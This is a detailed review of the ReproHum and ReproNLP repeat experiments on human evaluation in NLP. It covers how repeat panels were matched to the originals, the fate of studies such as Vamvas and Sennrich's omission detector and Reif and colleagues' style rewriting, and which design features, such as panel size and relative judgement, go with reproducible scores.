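A repeat team can match its evaluators to the original panel only on characteristics that somebody recorded. For example, of the 28 experiments that Belz and colleagues examined in detail, two required evaluators to be native speakers, and the researchers confirmed this in only one case. Another ten used a looser language criterion, usually a filter that limited a crowdsourcing task to workers in certain countries. A repeat team that copied such a filter would get whoever was working in those countries at the time, but if it tested its evaluators' English instead, its panel would be stricter than the original.

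Expertise is also hard to match. Nine of the 28 experiments used researchers as their experts, two used linguists and one used specialists in the subject of the texts. Belz and colleagues counted people as experts if the original authors said they were, since no better criterion was available.

On crowdsourcing sites, researchers often fix the number of judgements per item but let each worker judge as many items as they like. A repeat can therefore collect the same number of judgements from a very different number of people. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of story continuations, three people judged each continuation. Four workers did all the original judging for stories ending in an idiom, whereas one of the repeats used 35. Each original worker had far more influence on the scores, so the original result depended much more on individual taste. The number of workers in Hosking and Lapata's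 original study of paraphrases is unknown, and both repeats used 120.

The online services used in a study can also change. Lux and Vu reported playing speech samples in random order through Google Forms. When two laboratories repeated the study, Google Forms could no longer shuffle the questions and keep each answer matched to its recording. The organisers therefore gave both laboratories the same randomly drawn order, so every participant heard the samples in that order. If hearing a good recording first makes the next one seem worse, that effect no longer averages out across participants. Moving a study to a different crowdsourcing marketplace would cause a larger change, because the new site has its own workers and filters for selecting them.

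Crowdworkers can now paste a task into a chatbot and copy its answer, which makes studies harder to repeat. The studies ReproHum selected were published before ChatGPT was released, so their evaluators had little opportunity to do this. Researchers may notice machine-written prose in a free-text answer, but they can't tell from a rating of 4 whether a person or a chatbot chose it. The results of a repeat with many such workers would partly reflect a language model's output, and might agree with an LLM judge's ratings for that reason alone. Supervising evaluators in person would largely prevent this, but it would change the conditions of a study that originally ran online. None of the questions added in HEDS 3.0 asks whether evaluators used a language model.

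### Repeating the evaluation of a translation-error detector

One repeat from the first batch, for example, involved a program by Vamvas and Sennrich that looks for omissions and additions in machine translations. To find omissions, the program deletes one phrase at a time from the source sentence and calculates how probable the existing translation is given the shortened sentence. If "The old bridge is closed" is translated as "Die Brücke ist gesperrt", deleting "old" makes the German sentence more probable, which suggests that the translation left the word out. To find additions, the program does the same with the languages reversed.

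Two evaluators checked the program's output for translations from English into German. They saw a source sentence, its translation and a highlighted passage, and decided whether the translation of that passage was correct. They then chose from a list the kind of error they had found or, if there was none, a reason somebody might have thought there was one. Each judged about 700 passages after reading two pages of guidelines with six examples.

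Ondřej Plátek, Mateusz Lango and Ondřej Dušek of Charles University in Prague used the same passages, guidelines and interface as the original study. They looked for two NLP students who were native speakers of German and had very good English, like the original evaluators. They found students with the right languages at universities in Bielefeld and Munich, but one was studying public health rather than NLP. Another difference was that the original evaluators had worked in Zurich, where people speak a different variety of German.

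The interface caused the most trouble. Vamvas and Sennrich had adapted a free annotation program, which had since changed so much that their additions no longer worked. Installing the old version did not help, because some of the other software it needed was no longer available. With the organisers' permission, Plátek and colleagues wrote to Vamvas and Sennrich, who had kept a Docker image, a package containing the program and everything it needs to run. Plátek and colleagues recommend that all researchers publish their interfaces this way. They also found that the analysis script kept only the last judgement when a sentence had several highlighted passages. Correcting this added less than 4 per cent to the data.

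Klubička and Kelleher repeated the same experiment in Dublin. They had trouble running the Docker image and used a Google spreadsheet instead. Belz and Thomson give the results of all three studies as the share of highlighted passages that evaluators confirmed as translation errors of any kind:

| Suspected problem | Original (%) | Plátek and colleagues (%) | Klubička and Kelleher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
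| Addition | 7.4 | 6.8 | 9.5 |
| Omission | 39.4 | 22.1 | 35.3 |

The main finding, that the program is better at detecting omissions than additions, held in both repeats. Plátek and colleagues also roughly confirmed that many of the highlighted passages were errors of some other kind and that differences in sentence structure caused many false alarms. However, their evaluators confirmed far fewer errors for omissions, and the share of genuine omissions fell from 36.3 to 14.2 per cent.

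The published CV* values understate this difference because they are standard deviations that were not divided by the mean. Plátek and colleagues give 15.34 for errors of any kind among the suspected omissions and 19.56 for genuine omissions, which would both be in the "medium" band. The correct values are about 56 and 87, well into the "poor" band.

The reasons that evaluators selected explain most of the drop. When a translation left out something trivial or easily inferred, the form let evaluators treat the omission either as an error or as a reason why a correct translation might look wrong. The original evaluators chose one of these two options 132 times and called the translation wrong in 107 of those cases. The new evaluators did so 110 times and called the translation wrong in only seven. The two pairs apparently noticed a similar number of these omissions but disagreed about whether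 they counted as errors.

The new evaluators agreed with each other slightly more than the original pair did on whether translations were correct (κ = 0.60, compared with 0.53). They evidently shared an interpretation of the task that differed from the original pair's.

Surprisingly, the repeat with the original interface produced results further from the original than the repeat with a spreadsheet. This may be due to chance, since each study had only two evaluators. Belz and Thomson left the experiment out of their summary of CV* values because the scores were not fully comparable. Klubička and Kelleher used a corrected script from the original authors, while Plátek and colleagues corrected the script themselves, and the two versions gave different totals for the original data.

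### A change of aim after the first batch

For the first batch of repeats, the organisers tried to resolve every unclear detail so that all three studies of an experiment would be as similar as possible. Belz and Thomson report that laboratories still corrected the same error in different ways, and that some used different interfaces, told evaluators that the study was a repeat, or recruited very different numbers of people. For Lux and Vu's study, one laboratory had 157 evaluators and the other 37, compared with 34 in the original.

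The ban on contact between laboratories probably made some of this worse, because two teams that cannot talk to each other will not notice that they are solving the same problem differently. The organisers had already dealt with one such case centrally. Puduppully and Lapata had excluded crowdworkers who failed attention checks, but had no record of how the checks worked. The organisers discussed this with one of the authors and designed a systematic check, which both laboratories used.

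This became the general rule for the later batches. In their 2024 overview, Belz and Thomson call the earlier aim "ultimately infeasible" and argue that evaluations should be robust to minor differences anyway. When a detail was unclear, the laboratories now drafted solutions, and the project team turned them into one agreed solution for both. The laboratories still had no direct contact, but their designs no longer diverged. The organisers also planned to correct known errors before sending out the materials and to standardise the analysis scripts.

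### How far the announced redesign went

*Missing Information* had announced a more radical plan, in which two laboratories would run a standardised, corrected version of each experiment and the project would compare their results only with each other.

The later overviews show that this only partly happened. Two laboratories repeating the same experiment received the same design, but the organisers did not standardise designs across experiments, so each experiment kept its own scales, panel size and types of judgement.

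Belz and colleagues also continue to compare the repeats with the original experiment. For experiments with two repeats, they calculate the main CV* from the original scores and both sets of repeat scores. They report how well the two repeats agree with each other only alongside each repeat's agreement with the original. The 2025 overview does not explain why the plan changed.

One likely reason is that many of the second repeats were missing. The overviews of 2024 and 2025 cover 15 experiments from the later batches, and by 2025 two partner laboratories had completed repeats for only seven of them. For the other eight, the original was the only study in the project's design available for comparison with the new results. Researchers also want to know whether published findings hold, and they cannot learn this just by comparing two new studies with each other.

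However, because the calculation includes the original, a single number combines disagreement between the repeats with disagreement between the repeats and the original. In Liu and colleagues' evaluation of fluency, the two repeats correlated at 0.75 with each other but at −0.36 and 0.07 with the original, a pattern that the three-way CV* of 21.99 does not show. These correlations suggest that the method gives fairly stable results under the agreed design, and that something about the original was different.

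### Exact copies and corrected ones

The change of aim did not settle how closely a repeat should follow its original. The main argument for an exact copy is that if a laboratory changes the instructions and gets a different ranking, it cannot tell whether the first result was unreliable or the new instructions caused the change. Corrections would also differ from study to study, as Belz and colleagues noted, and so could distort comparisons between experiments.

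But an exact copy also reproduces the design's faults. The form in Vamvas and Sennrich's study let evaluators decide whether a trivial omission counted as an error, so the new pair, using the same form, could decide differently from the original evaluators. A shared fault can also make two studies agree, for example if both use a script that shows evaluators one system's texts under two names.

Whether a repeat should correct the original experiment's mistakes depends on what it is meant to test. To find out whether a published number is reliable, a laboratory has to follow the published method, including its mistakes. Most readers of NLP papers probably want to know whether one system really is better than another, which favours correcting the mistakes. But only a repeat that keeps them can show how far to trust results already in print.

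A laboratory can run an analysis both with and without the original mistake. Plátek and colleagues ran the faulty script and the corrected one on both the original data and their own, which took almost no extra work and showed that the error hardly changed the results. In Lin and colleagues' evaluation of dialogue summaries, three people rated the first ten items, but Lin and colleagues used only the ratings of the evaluator they considered most experienced. They did not explain what they meant by experience, so nobody could apply the same rule. The two teams that repeated the evaluation took a similar approach to Plátek and colleagues, reporting the results for each evaluator's ratings and for the average of all three.

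This doesn't work for mistakes made while collecting judgements, such as a confusing form or a badly randomised order. Testing both versions would require two new studies with separate evaluators, which doubles the cost. If a fault makes the scores meaningless, paying people to reproduce it seems hard to justify. For smaller faults, it is probably better to keep the original design and report the problem, because a correction might change the results more than the fault does.

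ReproHum's agreed solutions are a reasonable compromise, but they can lead both laboratories to make the same mistake. Suppose the summarisation paper did not say whether students had to read the whole article, and both laboratories were told to require it. If the original students had only skimmed the articles, the two repeats might agree closely with each other and contradict the original. This would look like strong evidence against the published ranking, even though both laboratories had relied on the same wrong guess.

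## What the repeat experiments found

Between 2021 and 2025, the shared tasks produced 46 repeats of studies in which people judged or labelled language data. ReproHum's partner laboratories carried out 34 of these, fewer than the 50 or more the project had planned. In half of the partners' repeats from the last two rounds, every pair of systems stayed in the same order as in the original study. Agreement on the scores ranged from almost perfect to very poor.

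### Five rounds

| Round | Repeats of human judgements | Who carried them out |
|---|---|---|
| ReproGen 2021 | 4 | Volunteer teams |
| ReproGen 2022 | 6 | Volunteer teams |
| ReproNLP 2023 | 12 | ReproHum partners |
| ReproNLP 2024 | 16 | ReproHum partners (14), other teams (2) |
| ReproNLP 2025 | 8 | ReproHum partners |

These figures leave out two submissions that dealt only with automatic metrics.

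Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021) report in *The ReproGen Shared Task on Reproducibility of Human Evaluations in NLG* that nine teams registered for the first round, but only four submitted a repeat. The other five mostly gave the cost and the amount of work as the reasons. Mean CV* ranged from 12, for an evaluation of Dutch football reports, to 72, for a comparison of texts with and without hedging phrases. The texts told students about their progress towards a postgraduate degree. The original evaluators were students, while those in the repeat were employees of a travel company, who may not have known the terms or cared much about what the texts said.

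One repeat from the second round shows how much results can vary even when the evaluators stay the same. *The 2022 ReproGen Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLG* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2022) describes how Huidrom and colleagues repeated an evaluation of a program that finds errors in generated text, first with the two original evaluators and then with two new ones. Mean CV* was 34 with the original pair and 39 with the new pair, so changing the evaluators added little to the variation. However, the original pair had worked from a shared understanding in the first evaluation and followed written instructions in the repeat.

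The published record probably makes reproducibility look somewhat better than it is. In 2021 Belz and colleagues wanted to include another team's repeat experiment in a survey, but left it out because an author of the original paper feared that readers would attribute the large gap in results to misconduct.

One of the 2024 submissions from outside ReproHum shows how disagreement between evaluators affects later work. Sasidharan Nair and colleagues had people relabel the sentiment of a set of texts that mix Malayalam and English. The number labelled "mixed feelings" rose from 70 to 144. The researchers then trained classifiers on the old and the new labels. According to Belz and Thomson, rebuilding a simple classifier from the original paper changed its scores slightly (a mean CV* of 8), but retraining it on the new labels changed them much more (48). For a larger classifier, the two changes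 had similar effects (23 and 24).

### Close agreement on paraphrases and summaries

Hosking and Lapata's evaluation of paraphrased questions is one of the clearest successes of reproduction. Crowdworkers saw a question with two rewritten versions from different systems and chose the one closest in meaning. The evaluation covered all six pairings of four systems, with 1,200 comparisons in total. A system's score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. Steen and Markert (2025) and Arvan and Parde, working in separate laboratories, each repeated the evaluation with 120 people. Both reports are numbered *ReproHum #0744-02*.

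| System | Original | Steen and Markert | Arvan and Parde |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 58 | 57 | 57 |
| Separator (Hosking and Lapata's own) | −6 | −3 | 1 |
| Latent BoW | −12 | −9 | −13 |
| DiPS | −39 | −46 | −45 |

Both repeats put all six pairs in the original order, which would happen by chance about once in 576 attempts. The mean CV* for the three studies is 4.11. Even the closest pair, Separator and Latent BoW, stayed 6 points apart in one repeat and were 15 apart in the other. Steen and Markert call the original highly reproducible given the extra material its authors supplied, but have some concerns about the task itself. A later evaluation by Hosking and colleagues, with almost the same design, reproduced equally well in two more repeats.

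The result is reliable only as a measure of how well the systems preserved meaning, which is what the evaluators judged. A system that barely changes a question will preserve its meaning very well, so the top-scoring system is not necessarily the best paraphraser.

The repeat of Bai and colleagues' evaluation matched the original even more closely. In the original, seven people chose the most and the least informative of four summaries for each of 60 documents, with the summaries in a different language from the documents. Supryadi and colleagues at Tianjin University repeated this with seven new evaluators. The reference summaries scored 0.26 in the original and 0.25 in the repeat, and Bai and colleagues' own system scored 0.06 and 0.08. One older system scored −0.13 both times, and the other scored −0.18 and −0.19. Belz and colleagues report a mean CV* of 1.08, the lowest for any human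 evaluation in ReproNLP. The close match was probably partly luck, since with seven evaluators the scores would normally differ by a few hundredths by chance.

### Lower ratings, similar conclusions

August and colleagues built a system that writes definitions of scientific terms at two levels of difficulty. They compared it with two others, GeDi and DExperts, using 50 terms, which gave 300 definitions. Two people, one of whom was an author of the paper, rated how fluent each definition was from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). Laboratories in Tilburg and Groningen each repeated the evaluation with two new people.

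| System | Original | Tilburg | Groningen |
|---|---|---|---|
| August and colleagues' system | 3.71 | 3.12 | 3.02 |
| GeDi | 3.20 | 2.57 | 2.40 |
| DExperts | 2.33 | 2.28 | 1.81 |

The Groningen team, Li and colleagues, also found that August and colleagues' system scored higher than GeDi by a similar margin in both experiments, 0.60 standard deviations in the original and 0.62 in the repeat. The claim that it writes more fluent definitions therefore held. But the original paper also described the system's definitions as close to "very" fluent, and an average of 3.02 does not support that.

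Li and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower scores. They did not have the original instructions for rating fluency, so they wrote new examples. The original evaluators had received training that the paper did not describe, and one of them was an author, who may have influenced the ratings. One of the new evaluators found the word "fluency" ambiguous and also marked definitions down for factual mistakes, which the original study assessed separately.

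The new evaluators often gave lower ratings than the original ones. Seven of the partners' repeats from 2024 and 2025 had people rate quality directly on a numerical scale, and in six of them the average rating fell for every system. The baselines and human-written texts also scored lower, so bias towards the authors' own system cannot explain the drop. The original evaluators may have been more generous because they knew the researchers. Readers may also have come to expect more of generated text since the original experiments, as Braun suggested after repeating Yao and colleagues' readability ratings. None of the repeats tested either explanation.

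In the seventh repeat, *ReproHum #0124-03*, Mahamood (2024) obtained scores much closer to the original ones. Castro Ferreira and colleagues had tested systems that choose how a text refers to people and things, for example by name or by pronoun. Sixty crowdworkers rated how clearly 144 short texts expressed the underlying data, on a scale from 1 to 7, and each text received ten ratings. Mahamood recruited 60 new people, and no average differed from the original by more than 0.29 points.

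Three of the 15 pairs did not keep their order, because the five systems had scored within 0.36 points of each other in the original. Mahamood still found that the paper's claims held, since the three neural systems again scored higher than the two simpler ones and lower than the human-written texts. The evidence for the first claim was weaker, however, as the best neural system's lead over the better simple system fell from 0.33 points to 0.12. Mahamood attributes the successful repeat partly to the original study's published interface, data and analysis code, although he had to reconstruct a missing database.

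### A fact check that no longer separated the systems

August and colleagues also had two people check 300 definitions for factual errors. They could look things up online and answered yes or no for each definition. A definition counted as wrong if both said it contained an error. Florescu and colleagues at the University of Bucharest repeated the check with two new evaluators.

| System | Both found an error, original (%) | Both found an error, repeat (%) | Average per evaluator, original (%) | Average per evaluator, repeat (%) |
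|---|---|---|---|---|
| August and colleagues' system | 16 | 57 | 27 | 67.5 |
| GeDi | 33 | 51 | 42.5 | 64.5 |
| DExperts | 67 | 54 | 76.5 | 66 |

The figures in the last two columns are halfway between the share of definitions in which both evaluators found an error and the share in which at least one did. In the original experiment, the evaluators found far more errors in DExperts' definitions than in those of August and colleagues' system. In the repeat, the two new evaluators found errors in about two thirds of each system's definitions.

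The two new evaluators agreed with each other on 73 to 79 per cent of each system's definitions, compared with 78 to 81 per cent for the original pair. Random answers with the same error rate would have matched only about 55 per cent of the time, so the new evaluators were not answering at random. They apparently shared a standard that differed from the original pair's.

The original and new evaluators may have treated nonsense differently. Li and colleagues reprint an example of DExperts' output: "In computer science and communication between-Consequently-integrates". One reader might call that an error, while another might decide that it makes no claim that could be wrong. This could explain why DExperts' error rate fell. The other two rates may have risen because the new evaluators were stricter about vague or incomplete definitions. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

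The claim that August and colleagues' system makes the fewest factual errors did not hold in the repeat. But the repeat does not show that it makes the most either, because with about 100 definitions per system, a difference between 51 and 57 per cent could easily be due to chance.

### A system that went from first to last

Reif and colleagues used a large language model to rewrite sentences in a different style. In the experiment ReproHum selected, the rewritten sentences were supposed to sound more positive. Six people rated 50 sentences from each of six sources, scoring from 0 to 100 how well each sentence kept its original meaning. Onderková and colleagues at Charles University repeated the evaluation with six new people. The original paper showed the results only as a bar chart, so they estimated the original scores by counting pixels.

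| Source | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 90.3 | 45.8 |
| Unsupervised machine translation | 86.8 | 73.3 |
| Augmented zero-shot (Reif and colleagues' own) | 86.5 | 65.1 |
| Dual RL | 85.3 | 68.2 |
| People | 85.3 | 74.8 |
| Zero-shot | 69.7 | 49.4 |

Only 6 of the 15 pairs of sources kept their order, which is no better than chance. However, five of the six sources had scored within 5 points of each other in the original, so their order meant little. Only two of the ten pairs among them kept their order. The sixth source, zero-shot, was at least 15 points behind the others, and four of its five pairs kept their order.

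Reif and colleagues' main idea was to include examples of other kinds of rewriting in the prompt (augmented zero-shot) rather than only an instruction (zero-shot). This gained 16.8 points in the original experiment and 15.7 in the repeat, a very close match on the paper's most important comparison despite the low rank agreement. Results against the other systems were less stable, with their method level with machine translation in the original but 8 points behind in the repeat.

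The drop of 44 points for the paraphrase system remains unexplained. The other sources lost between 10 and 21 points, so the cause is probably specific to that system. The two panels may have disagreed about what "meaning" includes when a sentence's sentiment is supposed to change, or the outputs may have been mixed up. In 2025 Belz and colleagues were still waiting for the second repeat.

A mix-up of this kind probably did happen in Lux and Vu's study of German synthetic speech. Listeners compared recordings made with a new training method and a standard one, each tested on two speech systems, Tacotron and FastSpeech. In the original, listeners preferred the new method by 52 to 11 per cent with Tacotron and the standard one by 31 to 25 per cent with FastSpeech. In the larger of the two repeats, 157 listeners clearly preferred the new method with FastSpeech (50 to 12 per cent), and the two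 methods tied with Tacotron.

Swapping the names of the two speech systems raises this repeat's correlation with the original from 0.00 to 0.99, and the other repeat's from 0.26 to 0.83. Belz and Thomson consider a mix-up of the audio files likely but could not confirm it. Both laboratories used the files that the organisers had collected, so a mix-up could make the two repeats agree with each other and contradict the original even if the original finding was right.

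### Two laboratories, different answers

Atanasova et al. tested whether a system writes better justifications for fact-checking verdicts if it learns to predict the verdict at the same time. Three colleagues with fact-checking experience ranked three justifications for each claim by how well they covered the important points, with ties allowed. A lower average rank is better. Loakman and Lin describe one repeat in *ReproHum #0087-01*, in which three doctoral students ranked justifications for 40 claims. Gao, Ruan and Wan at Peking University describe another in a report with the same number.

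| Justification | Original | Loakman and Lin | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.48 | 1.58 | 2.18 |
| System trained on both tasks | 1.68 | 1.83 | 1.62 |
| System trained on justifications only | 1.89 | 2.03 | 1.93 |

Loakman and Lin's evaluators ranked the two systems and the human-written justifications in the same order as in the original study. Gao and colleagues' evaluators put the human-written justifications last, so only one of the three pairwise comparisons, the one between the two systems, matched the original. Evaluators in all three studies therefore agreed on whether the new training method helps, but disagreed on how good the human-written justifications were.

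Loakman and Lin attribute the variation to the small panels and the subjective criterion. The evaluators within each panel also disagreed considerably. One of Loakman and Lin's three evaluators preferred the better system's justifications to the human-written ones, and one of the original three must have given many ties, because their average ranks for all three sources were between 1.21 and 1.42. Krippendorff's α was 0.35 in Loakman and Lin's repeat and 0.20 in Gao and colleagues'. With so little agreement, replacing one of three evaluators can change the order.

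The disagreement over Puduppully and Lapata's summaries of basketball games is harder to explain. Crowdworkers saw two summaries of the same game and chose the better one for grammar, coherence or conciseness. The summaries came from people, from a program that fills in templates, and from three neural systems, one of them Puduppully and Lapata's own. There were 200 comparisons, each judged by three workers. Laboratories in Chicago and Tilburg repeated the evaluation. On grammar, the scores, again from −100 to 100, were:

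| Source | Original | Chicago | Tilburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 14 | 9 |
| RBF | 13 | 9 | −10 |
| Macro (Puduppully and Lapata's own) | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| ED+CC | 5 | −8 | −20 |
| Template program | −62 | −23 | 17 |

The template program came last on all three criteria in the original study and in Chicago, but first on all three in Tilburg. Neither the Tilburg team nor Belz and Thomson could explain this. The gap between the highest and lowest scores for grammar also shrank from 100 points to about 37 in both repeats, so the new panels distinguished between the texts much less clearly. Careless work or real differences of opinion among the workers could cause this. The results for Puduppully and Lapata's own system were more consistent, since none of the three studies found a significant difference between it and the other neural systems.

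Feng and colleagues' evaluation of meeting summaries also had two repeats with very different results. Four people rated the informativeness of 70 summaries from 1 to 5. Human-written summaries averaged 4.70 in the original and 4.60 in a repeat at Charles University, but only 2.40 in one at Bielefeld. Across all seven sources of summaries, the correlation with the original was 0.99 for Charles University and 0.01 for Bielefeld. The human-written summaries account for much of that difference. Even so, 18 of the 21 pairs of sources were in the same order as in the original at Charles University, and only 12 were at Bielefeld.

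A change in how often evaluators chose "equal" explains much of the apparent failure to reproduce Liu and colleagues' results. Evaluators read the beginning of a text and two continuations, one by Liu and colleagues' system, DExperts, and one by a baseline. They then chose the more fluent continuation or marked the two as equal. González-Corbelle, Vivel-Couso and colleagues (2024), in *ReproHum #0927-3*, repeated all 960 comparisons with 90 people. They had to switch crowdsourcing sites, from Mechanical Turk to Prolific, and adapt the entry requirements.

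| Baseline | DExperts preferred / baseline preferred, original (%) | DExperts preferred / baseline preferred, repeat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30 / 30 | 35 / 33 |
| DAPT | 26 / 35 | 30 / 41 |
| PPLM | 37 / 31 | 39 / 33 |
| GeDi | 36 / 28 | 36 / 35 |

Belz and Thomson count only two of the four findings as confirmed, because they take the most common answer as the finding. In the original, that answer was "equal" for the comparisons with GPT-2 and DAPT. In the repeat, the share of "equal" answers fell from between 33 and 40 per cent to between 28 and 32 per cent, and "equal" was not the most common answer for any baseline. Among evaluators who had a preference, however, DExperts was still chosen less often than DAPT, more often than PPLM and GeDi, and about as often as GPT-2. In the other repeat, by Dinkar and colleagues, "equal" was less common still, at about 20 per cent, and DExperts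 was chosen slightly more often than DAPT, by 42 to 40 per cent.

### What a single failed repeat can show

A repeat experiment uses a new sample of evaluators and has errors of its own. If it contradicts the original, either panel, or both, may have been unusual. Belz and colleagues make the same point about their disputed cases, for which they also collected scores from language models, and stress that a repeat can be an outlier even if the laboratory did nothing wrong.

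The summarisation study shows how easily this can happen. Suppose system A's true lead over B, averaged over all possible panels, is 0.3 points, and the lead found by a single panel typically varies around that by 0.3. About one panel in six would then put B ahead, and two panels would disagree about the order roughly a quarter of the time, even if neither laboratory made a mistake.

Seven of the experiments from 2024 and 2025 have two repeats. In three of them, both laboratories confirmed the whole order. In two others, Atanasova and colleagues' study and Gu and colleagues' comparison of medical summaries, only one laboratory did. Feng and colleagues' study had one fairly good repeat and one poor one. So for three of the seven, a reader with only one repeat would have reached a different conclusion depending on which laboratory ran it.

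When new evaluators judge the same texts and the ranking of the systems changes, the original lead was probably not large compared with the variation between panels, unless something went wrong with the materials. A similar drop in every system's scores suggests a stricter panel, while a large change for only one system, as with Reif and colleagues' paraphrase system, is a reason to check the files. More repeats would help to separate these explanations, but in August and colleagues' fact check, where one pair of people contradicts another, there is no good reason to trust either result more.

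### How often scores and rankings held

Belz and colleagues list CV* for 26 combinations of experiment and criterion from 2023 to 2025. By their bands, reproducibility was good for eight, medium for 13 and poor for five. This count mixes comparisons of two studies with comparisons of three and treats Lux and Vu's labels as swapped. The worst case was Kasner and Dušek's count of repetitions in generated texts. They evaluated the outputs themselves and found no repetitions for three of their six systems. The new evaluators found between 9 and 13 for each of those three, which raised the mean CV* to 150.

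For rankings, the 2024 and 2025 overviews provide comparable figures on 22 repeats of 15 experiments by ReproHum partners:

| Result | Held | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems in the original order | 116 | 154 |
| Repeats with every pair in the original order | 11 | 22 |
| Experiments in which every repeat kept the whole order | 6 | 15 |

About 75 per cent of system pairs kept the same order in the repeat, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random ordering. The share hardly changes when comparisons with human-written reference texts are left out (93 of 123) or when each repeat is given equal weight (76 per cent). The 2023 overview has no comparable count, but Belz and Thomson report that none of that year's repeats reproduced the system ranks on every criterion.

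These figures do not mean that a quarter of the original claims were wrong. Many of the pairs that changed order were nearly tied in the original, and the count includes pairs the authors had made no claim about. In the studies by Reif, Atanasova and Castro Ferreira and their colleagues, the main comparison came out the same way in the repeat, though other pairs did not. However, the original authors had kept their materials and agreed to a repeat, so results in the wider literature may be less reproducible than these.

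ReproNLP's partners repeated experiments from papers published between 2018 and 2022. The repeats test the method of asking people to judge texts, which researchers still use. Most of the systems in those papers are long out of date, so an error rate for DExperts' definitions doesn't show how often a current model gets a definition wrong. Newer systems may make the method harder to use reliably, because fluent outputs of similar quality leave smaller differences for a panel to detect.

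## Which features go with repeatable results, and how many evaluators are needed

In their 2025 overview, Belz and colleagues looked for design features that might explain why scores were much closer in some repeats than in others. Their table of the repeats from 2023 to 2025 has 26 rows, one for each quality criterion in each experiment. Each row gives the mean CV* (lower is better) and details such as the number of evaluators and the type of judgement.

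Belz and colleagues report that scores tended to be closer when an evaluation had more evaluators, few response options or relative judgements. Scores tended to be further apart when evaluators had to count things or do something mentally demanding. The medians support some of these patterns better than others:

| Feature | Rows | Median CV* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven or more evaluators | 14 | 13.2 | 1.1 to 84.8 |
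| Fewer than seven evaluators | 12 | 27.5 | 2.8 to 149.7 |
| Up to three response options | 17 | 15.7 | 1.1 to 58.7 |
| More options, or a count | 9 | 26.9 | 3.4 to 149.7 |
| Relative judgement | 11 | 20.5 | 1.1 to 33.9 |
| Direct rating | 10 | 18.2 | 2.8 to 58.7 |
| Classification | 2 | 17.0 | 15.7 to 18.4 |
| Count | 3 | 84.8 | 11.9 to 149.7 |

Where nobody knows how many evaluators the original study had, the grouping uses the number in the repeats.

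### Larger panels

The number of evaluators has the clearest association with CV*. Of the 14 rows with seven or more evaluators, 13 have a CV* below 23. The exception is an experiment by Puduppully and Lapata, in which crowdworkers counted how many facts in generated sports reports contradicted the data. Of the 12 rows with fewer evaluators, eight have a CV* above 25. Three of the other four come from one paper by Lin and colleagues, in which three people scored dialogue summaries from 0 to 2.

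A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, but it doesn't prove that larger panels made the results more reproducible. The large panels were mostly crowdworkers, who usually had simple tasks such as choosing between two texts. Small panels more often had slow or specialised tasks, such as checking scientific definitions. The dividing line of seven evaluators is also arbitrary, and Belz and colleagues chose it after seeing the results.

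### Fewer response options

Belz and colleagues note that nearly all the experiments with a CV* below 11 had at most three response options. This is true of seven of the nine such rows in their table (they write seven of eight in the text). But 17 of all 26 rows have at most three options, so we would expect about six of the nine to have that few even if the number of options made no difference. Some results also clearly break the pattern, such as the CV* of 3.44 for Castro Ferreira and colleagues' seven-point clarity ratings and 58.71 for August and colleagues' yes-or-no fact check.

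The effect of the number of options is hard to separate from that of the type of judgement. Ten of the 11 relative-judgement rows have at most three options, usually because evaluators chose between two texts. Among direct ratings, the median CV* is 9.9 with up to three options and 26.9 with more, but three of the five rows in the first group come from one paper, by Lin and colleagues.

### Relative judgement against direct rating

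Belz and colleagues give an average CV* of 16.35 for relative judgement and 23.06 for direct rating, and conclude that relative judgement seems to have the edge. The difference of 6.7 points is slightly smaller than its own standard error, which is about 7. Its size, and even its direction, depends on how one summarises the table:

| Comparison | Relative judgement | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|
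| Mean of all rows | 16.4 | 23.1 |
| Median of all rows | 20.5 | 18.2 |
| Mean of rows that compare three studies | 19.2 | 20.5 |
| Mean with one value per paper | 15.2 | 24.9 |
| Mean for 2024 and 2025, two-study values only | 14.3 | 31.5 |

The overall means mix two-study and three-study values of CV*, which are not comparable. The last row of the table avoids this problem but leaves out the 2023 repeats, including Lin and colleagues' very consistent direct ratings. The overall mean for direct rating also depends heavily on two experiments, August and colleagues' fact check and Feng and colleagues' meeting summaries. Without them, it would be 14.5, lower than the mean for relative judgement.

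Part of the advantage of relative judgement comes from how researchers calculate the scores. With direct rating, a stricter panel can lower every system's score, as happened in most of the recent repeats. Relative judgement prevents this if a system's score is its share of wins minus its share of losses, because the scores of all the systems then add up to zero.

Rank agreement does not have this problem. In the ReproHum partners' repeats from 2024 and 2025, 45 of 52 system pairs (87 per cent) kept their order with relative judgement, compared with 60 of 87 (69 per cent) with direct rating. However, 24 of those 45 pairs come from repeats of two paraphrase studies that share authors and a design. Without them, the share for relative judgement falls to 75 per cent. This is only weak evidence that relative judgement gives more stable rankings.

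Three experiments on how well a text preserves meaning offer the closest comparison between relative judgement and direct rating. The two with relative judgement had a CV* of 4.11 and 6.15, and the one with direct rating had 29.86. But the first two are those same paraphrase studies, and their repeats had at least 120 evaluators each. The third, by Reif and colleagues, had six evaluators and used a slider from 0 to 100. The panel size, the scale or the type of judgement could each explain the difference.

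### Counting and difficult tasks

The highest CV* in the table, 149.72, is for Kasner and Dušek's count of repetitions. The original study found no repetitions for three of the six systems, which inflates this figure because CV* is always 199.4 when only one of two studies finds any repetitions, however many it finds. A fourth system went from 1 repetition to 11.

The counts also differed for the other two systems, neither of which had a zero. Belz and Thomson report 79 and 41 repetitions for them in the original and 156 and 84 in the repeat, which gives CV* values of 65 and 69. The new evaluators found about twice as many, perhaps because they included kinds of repetition left out of the original count. The order of the systems changed less, with 11 of 15 pairs staying the same. Three of the other four pairs were ties in the original between systems with no repetitions.

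Counting does not always give poor repeatability. When panels counted facts in Puduppully and Lapata's evaluation, CV* was 11.88 for facts that the data supported and 84.78 for facts that it contradicted. Contradicted facts are probably much rarer, which would inflate their CV*, but they may also be harder to recognise.

The evidence on demanding tasks is less clear, because the table contains no measure of difficulty. Belz and colleagues give the fact check as an example of a complex task with poor reproducibility. However, when three or four people rated how informative summaries of conversations were, CV* was 7.18 for Lin and colleagues and 55.52 for Feng and colleagues. Feng and colleagues' evaluators worked with meeting transcripts several pages long, but they also used a finer scale. Belz and Thomson mention as an exception Liu and colleagues' evaluation of fluency, which they regard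 as fairly simple to judge. Its CV* was 22 even though both repeats had at least 90 evaluators.

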